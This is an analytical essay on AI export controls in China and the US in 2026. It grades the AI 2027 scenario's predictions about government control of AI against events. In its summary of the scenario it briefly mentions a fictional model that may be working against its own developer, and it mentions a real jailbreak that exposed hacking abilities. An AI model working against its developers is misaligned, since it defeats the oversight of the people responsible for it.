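In July, unnamed sources said Chinese officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had added to officials' concern. Ten days later, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", but in the same speech he also asked for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control.

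On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public could comment until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final list by early December. The announcement (商务部, 2026) also requires companies, with immediate effect, to register with the commerce ministry before exporting anything on the draft list.

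The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", the next category down. It would also restrict very large models. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the threshold as 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, adds two criteria: 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 order, and capability that ranks in the world's top ten. The post does not explain how the criteria combine.

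A bank in Brazil might want to use a Chinese company's model that is above these thresholds but was trained without sensitive data. The commerce ministry's published answers, 商务部 (2026), imply the following treatment once the list is final.

| What the company does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets the bank send prompts over the internet | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil | Automatic licence or similar |
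| Installs the model on the bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence or similar |

The bank could download and install published weights itself, so an ordinary licence mainly matters for models that the company keeps closed. Weights that are already public would be exempt. The company could therefore find it harder to provide a model to one foreign customer than to publish it for everyone. This makes sense if the government wants to promote open models, but less sense if its main worry is misuse.

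Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that the companies did not immediately reply to Reuters and that The Next Web could not verify the post. Yuyuan Tantian had an obvious interest in calming foreign customers.

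No public evidence shows that China blocked an open release in 2026, but if a company quietly kept a model closed after meeting with officials, that decision would leave no trace. Releases that once needed no export paperwork now must go through a government system. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it could stop the outflow without doing so yet. That seems right, since officials could turn an automatic licence into an ordinary one much faster than they could build a licensing system from nothing.

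The registration rule also covers the route Manus took. It applies when the owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity, so a start-up with listed technology would now have to register with the ministry before moving that technology to a Singapore parent. Registering is not the same as getting approval, but officials would learn of the move before a buyer appeared.

### How the aims compare with American ones

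China's filing system mainly tests a model's outputs, while American reviewers test its capabilities. China also tries to keep its researchers in the country, and American measures are meant to keep foreigners from gaining access to models and secrets. These differences generally hold, but there are exceptions in both countries.

China has also begun to regulate dangerous AI abilities. The October draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. The commerce ministry justified this partly by the danger of such technology reaching "non-state actors". An official but non-binding safety framework from September 2025 also covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Neither document requires developers to test for such abilities before release, and the export ban would not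 stop domestic companies from using the technology.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order is much weaker than the Chinese filing rule because it applies only to government purchases and leaves companies free to sell other models to the public.

The United States has also tried to keep know-how from leaving the country. Since October 2022, its export rules have restricted American citizens and permanent residents from helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China. The rules do not stop anyone from travelling, whereas a Chinese engineer under an exit ban cannot leave the country even to attend a conference or visit family.

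The two governments also define exports differently. Under Lutnick's June letter, a foreigner's remote use of Fable needed a licence, while AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft excludes such use. The exclusion reflects commercial interest as well as principle, because Chinese developers want foreign customers. Yuyuan Tantian presents the difference as a deeper one, claiming that Washington sorts countries into friends and rivals while Beijing regulates technology by objective criteria. But Beijing also has preferred partners, since the commerce ministry promises easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes.

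Some researchers face both American security vetting and Chinese travel restrictions. A Chinese engineer at an American company may have to answer a security reviewer's questions about her family in Hangzhou. If she goes home to work for DeepSeek, she may later need permission to leave. Each government's precautions make it harder for her to work in one country while keeping her ties to the other, and it is now harder to move back if she regrets her choice.

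## The AI 2027 scenario and other forecasts compared with events

Before most of these measures existed, several writers tried to predict how governments would take control of AI. The best-known prediction is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and four co-authors drew on trends in computing, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models progress during 2027 from doing much of the company's programming to outperforming people at every mental task.

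Most of the debate about AI 2027 has been about whether AI could improve as fast as the scenario describes. The scenario also includes a fairly specific forecast of how the American government would respond.

### Government control of OpenBrain

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Defense Department begins to buy much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for hacking, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy slows it down. The scenario's notes specify an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules, and a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. The authors are not at all confident about this choice of contract.

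In the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2 in January 2027, which it updates every day and keeps for its own research. Only 200 employees and 50 officials know what the model can do. The officials are divided as follows: 15 from the White House, ten each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and five from the AI safety institute that has since become CAISI.

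In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the government in February. It does so because the executive branch could stop it, while Congress and the courts are too slow to, and because the White House can do it favours, such as overriding state laws. Officials are most interested in the model's hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staffer writes a memo setting out the president's options. His advisers, who come from the technology industry, talk him out of nationalisation, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. China then steals Agent-2, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

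In AI 2027, by May 2027 the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. Some non-Americans, people with "suspect political views" and AI safety sympathisers lose their roles or their jobs. The safety sympathisers are removed because officials fear they will talk to outsiders. The company can manage without these employees because AI does most of the work. One spy, who is not a Chinese citizen, gets through the vetting, and the government catches the spy in August by wiretapping employees.

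In October a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The government responds by expanding the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and executives, who manage OpenBrain together. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after staff protest.

In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The AI Futures Project calls this "soft nationalization" and makes it depend on the consent of the competitors' leaders, who agree not to sue and get seats on the committee.

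The clearance rule is the least realistic of these steps as written. The Institute for Law & AI found that even a Secret clearance typically takes a citizen several months, so clearing a whole company in two months would need extraordinary priority. The story probably also understates the effect on foreigners, because nearly all non-citizens are ineligible for a clearance. OpenBrain would lose far more than "some" of them unless the government changed the rules.

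### Why London knows nothing

AI 2027 describes US allies as "out of the loop" in May 2027. OpenBrain had promised to share models with UK AISI before deployment, but "defined deployment to only include external deployment". The company uses its best model only internally, so under that definition it has not deployed the model and does not have to let UK AISI test it.

In July OpenBrain sells the public a cheaper and weaker version of its latest model, Agent-3. The promise would presumably entitle Britain to see that version, but not the full Agent-3 or the Agent-4 that follows in September. Britain could therefore receive every model it was promised and still be months behind. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there.

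In AI 2027, a company's definition keeps Britain out at first, but from August the White House decides what allies may see. It wants goodwill in case of a conflict with China, so it gives the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to Agent-3. After the October leak, the allies learn that they have been seeing obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

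### Other forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that officials who understood its military value would not leave it in a start-up's hands. He also thought a single project with a clear chain of command could use its lead over China to slow down for safety work, which competing companies could not risk doing.

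Aschenbrenner expected the companies to join a government project more or less voluntarily, rather than be seized. They would work with the Pentagon much as large defence contractors do, and their core researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted close allies inside the project, as Britain was in the wartime work on the atomic bomb. Almost the opposite happens to Britain in *AI 2027*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post written about 18 months before his deadline, found growing national-security involvement but no project, and marked the prediction open.

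In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It argued that the first country to get AGI could shift the balance of power, so the United States should pay to be first. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI and cloud-computing companies and a DX rating for their supplies. *AI 2027*, published five months later, uses the same rating. The commission's proposal was a recommendation rather than a forecast, so it cannot be scored for accuracy. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, invites comparison with the Manhattan Project, but it aims to apply AI to science at the national laboratories.

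Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argued in 2024 that the government would choose "soft nationalisation", a milder course than the fictional consolidation of November 2027. A full takeover, it argued, would face legal and political resistance and could damage the companies' ability to innovate. Officials could get most of the control they wanted through narrower measures, such as security rules, contract terms and a say in management, and could add more as the risks grew.

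Events in 2026 look more like this forecast than the other two. Officials used contract terms, an export letter and approval of trusted partners. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in June senior officials reportedly discussed acquiring shares in the major AI companies, and Sam Altman floated the idea of OpenAI giving some up voluntarily. But Convergence Analysis's forecast was easier to get right, since almost any new control short of a takeover would have confirmed it.

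*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether the government will or should create such a project. It warns that a project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than the present arrangement does, and it suggests the Defense Production Act as a possible legal route to creating one.

### The scenarios and the events side by side

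| Case | Legal tool | Who decided | Who was excluded | What allies were told | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: clearances, May 2027 | Term in a defence contract | The administration | Some non-Americans, people with suspect politics, AI safety sympathisers | Nothing | No end given |
| *AI 2027*: Britain, May 2027 | None | OpenBrain | UK AISI | Nothing until August, then a little | About three months, then partial access |
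| *AI 2027*: consolidation, November 2027 | Defense Production Act | The president, with the companies' consent | Five competitors, as independent developers | Not described | No end given |
| Aschenbrenner: government project, 2027–28 | Not specified | The government, with the companies' cooperation | Researchers outside the secure site | Close allies take part | No end given |
| Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, 2026 | Two supply-chain laws | Hegseth | Anthropic, as a supplier | Not aimed at allies | Since March; one designation still stands |
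| Export order, June 2026 | Letter under export law | Lutnick | Foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's staff | No reasons in the letter | 18 days |
| UK access, September 2026 | None; a request | White House cyber office | UK AISI | That American tests came first, through the press | Start unknown; reportedly dropped by 11 October |

In *AI 2027*, the government acts more or less as one and deals with one dominant company, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The real decisions came from several offices, which did not always agree. Some officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding the company. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

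The leading AI company has a smaller lead than in AI 2027, which gives the government more choice of suppliers. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic, whereas the Pentagon in the scenario would have had to accept a much weaker model. The smaller lead also makes the scenario's consolidation harder to imagine, because a company almost level with the leader has little reason to give up its computers, and Anthropic went to court over a much less drastic measure.

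#### Did clearances keep foreigners out?

AI 2027 includes a fictional security clearance rule, but the June 2026 order used export law to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's models, and it applied to customers as well as staff. The two measures also exclude different people. A green card holder could have kept working under the order but would lose his job under the clearance rule. Export law, unlike the clearance rule, gives officials no way to remove an American for his politics or his views on AI safety.

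Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that some OpenAI employees will get security clearances under the company's 2026 Pentagon contract so that they can check on OpenAI's models inside the Pentagon's systems. The clearances therefore help OpenAI supervise its customer, rather than helping the government control who works at the company, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI says it will also enforce its limits with technical systems it plans to build.

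In 2026 the government has used export law rather than the security clearances that AI 2027 depicts for May 2027, but that may change. The National Security Agency is reportedly considering clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography. If they are adopted, the scenario will have been right about clearances for at least one field of research, though the government will have used export law first.

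The AI 2027 scenario has no close equivalent of the June order's effect on customers. OpenBrain itself decides what to release, and the model it sells in July 2027 is extremely resistant to jailbreaks. In reality, a jailbreak prompted the order, and OpenAI then had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers after officials judged it to have similar abilities, according to a July article in Fortune (2026).

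#### Did a definition keep Britain out?

The White House's request that American officials test new models first better explains why Mythos 5.1 was withheld from UK AISI than OpenBrain's definition does. That definition could not have justified withholding the model, because Anthropic had deployed it externally by releasing it to American organisations, even though the general public could not use it.

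But the request may have come after Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so it may have skipped the tests before anyone asked it to. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the company had not explained its decision.

The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW. But Google acknowledged in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. The Google case is closer to the fictional one, since a company rather than the White House seems to have decided when Britain would get the model.

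The loophole that OpenBrain uses in AI 2027 also exists in reality, because the developers' promises to Britain still do not require testing before internal use. Secrecy would be harder to maintain than in the scenario, where allies do not discover how little they have seen until October 2027. British officials knew within days that they had not received Mythos 5.1. Semafor reported that by 9 September prominent American organisations on the left and right were demanding that the White House publish its testing framework.

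### Which dates have arrived

Only two of AI 2027's dated predictions about government control were due by early December 2026. In one, the Chinese government sets out in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research and merge the best researchers into a single group.

| Fictional date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research | Due; no public sign of it |
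| Late 2026 | Pentagon greatly increases its contracts with the leading company | Due; began early, with several companies |
| February 2027 | Briefings on an unreleased model; nationalisation memo | Not due; officials already test unreleased models |
| May 2027 | Clearances for everyone working on the models; removals | Not due |
| May 2027 | Britain uninformed because of a definition | Not due |
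| August 2027 | Limited access for allies; plans to seize data centres | Not due |
| October 2027 | Oversight Committee | Not due |
| November 2027 | Merger of American projects, in one ending only | Not due |

China tightened its control over researchers and exports in 2026, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and the others remained separate companies. "AI 2027" was more accurate about the Pentagon. The department gave OpenAI an "other transaction" agreement in June 2025, the form guessed in the scenario, and made similar awards to three competitors that summer. The scenario was right about the direction, but it placed the change about a year too late and wrongly predicted a quiet arrangement centred on one company.

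### Why one vivid story is hard to grade

A scenario with many details is almost certain to get some of them wrong, even if good forecasters wrote it. If it has ten independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or less than 3 percent. Real steps are not independent, since a government that demands clearances is also more likely to want a seat on a management committee, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 70 percent.

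Always choosing the most likely event would also make a scenario too calm. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for each month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises.

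He also explained how literally to take the parts about government. AI 2027 was meant to describe the overall level of government involvement that its authors thought most likely, with details they knew were individually unlikely. That is a reasonable way to write, but it lets a defender dismiss any wrong detail as incidental. The explanation would be more convincing if AI 2027 had marked in April 2025 which claims were predictions about the overall level of involvement and which were filled-in details.

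Whether the forecast counts as correct can also depend on how it is described, even when each description is accurate. Foreigners did lose access to frontier models, so a supporter can say the June order fulfilled the prediction eleven months early. A critic can reply that AI 2027 predicted security clearances, imposed by contract, for the staff of a company that kept its best models secret, and that none of this happened.

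### How to choose criteria without hindsight

The best way to judge forecasts fairly is to write the questions before the answers are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters answered set questions about AI abilities in the year ahead, and the organisers compared their answers with the results. In *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, on the prediction market Manifold, users turned sentences from the scenario into questions with a deadline and bet on them. In spring 2026 they put the chance that China would nationalise AI research at 9 percent.

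One question that could test the clearance passage is "By 31 May 2027, will an American government contract require a clearance for everyone who works on a leading developer's unreleased models?" The question should name acceptable evidence, such as the contract itself or confirmation by the company. A rule covering only cryptographers would count as a no, even if it resembled the story. Anyone who would give the scenario credit for such a rule can write a separate question about it now.

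Grading the outcome, the tool, the decision-maker and the date separately makes it less tempting to pick whichever description suits the argument. On the September request, the story gets the outcome right, since Britain missed a test of an important model. It gets the tool and the decision-maker wrong and is eight months late.

A fair interim score would include only predictions whose dates have passed. If a grader also counts predictions that came true early but excuses those not yet due, the scenario can only gain points before its deadlines. Scored only on past dates, *AI 2027* has one partial success and one failure on government control, too few to support any conclusion about its authors' judgement.

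A grader should also compare *AI 2027* with a rival forecast, because some predictions are easy. Many people in April 2025 could have guessed that the Pentagon would buy more AI. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives the clearance rule a 60 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, they score 0.16 and 0.81 if the rule is adopted, and 0.36 and 0.01 if it never is. *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for the government actions it describes, so nobody can calculate its Brier score on them.

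The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, charted several possible futures by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the best systems. Events have already ruled out its "Plateau" scenario, in which models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. Readers can ask which of the remaining futures the world is moving towards, though broad scenarios are harder to prove wrong than a story with specific dates.

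### Calendar dates or triggers

In AI 2027, the fictional officials respond to what the models can do, so the timing of their actions depends on the scenario's forecast of AI progress. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The result depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, gave 75 percent.

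At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the 25 months from publication to May 2027 would become about 38, and the clearance rule would be due in mid-2028. Someone grading the forecast by its original date might therefore mark it wrong a year before the scenario's reasoning would require the rule. But adjusting the date for pace can also become an excuse, so graders should fix both the question and the adjustment in advance.

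AI's hacking ability seems to have predicted government action better than its overall progress did. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more readable, predicted that AI would frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. Events in 2026 fit that prediction well: Trump's executive order defines the models it covers by hacking skill alone, and officials justified the June order by citing a jailbreak that they said exposed such abilities. The government in the scenario also worries most about hacking, but not until February 2027. This focus on hacking may be the scenario's most useful correct prediction about government, since it helps explain why officials acted on models that companies were selling, months before anyone in the story would have.

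### What the authors and critics have said since

When *AI 2027* was published, its team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Those estimates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators on 30 September that there was about an even chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

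In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as the next year. If these forecasts are right, the government steps that the scenario dates to 2027 may be tested on schedule after all.

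Critics have focused on the model behind the original dates. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal had found real problems in it, and that the group had changed the model in response. He rejected titotal's broader argument that such exercises have little value. He was also disappointed that other people had written so few good alternative scenarios.

*Reevaluating AI 2027* argues that AI 2027 was wrong to expect progress to keep accelerating without new kinds of model. It cites the length of programming tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a person would need. This rose from 30 minutes in April 2025 to 90 minutes in February 2026, more slowly than the earlier trend. But the same data put Mythos Preview at 186 minutes in April 2026, a doubling in under two months, which weakens the criticism.

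A dispute on the blog Second Thoughts shows how a grade can change without any new events. A critic cited a very low score for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the authors replied that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the starting point, April 2025, not because it had found much slower growth since then.

In 2025, forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected superhuman programmers to arrive later than AI 2027 predicted, partly because governments would intervene. A year later, they found many of the scenario's details "scarily close" to reality. Governments did intervene in 2026, but mostly to delay releases and restrict access, which left companies free to keep using their models for research. The reported pause in AI cryptography work is an exception, but it affects only one field. FutureSearch may have correctly predicted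 that governments would intervene but overestimated how much this would slow the laboratories.

The story may also have influenced the people it describes. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The authors said in 2025 that they hoped their forecast would not come true, and in July 2026 they published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. If an official reads that the British government is not told and decides to brief it, the prediction will fail partly because it was published, and a grader could not easily tell this from an ordinary mistake.
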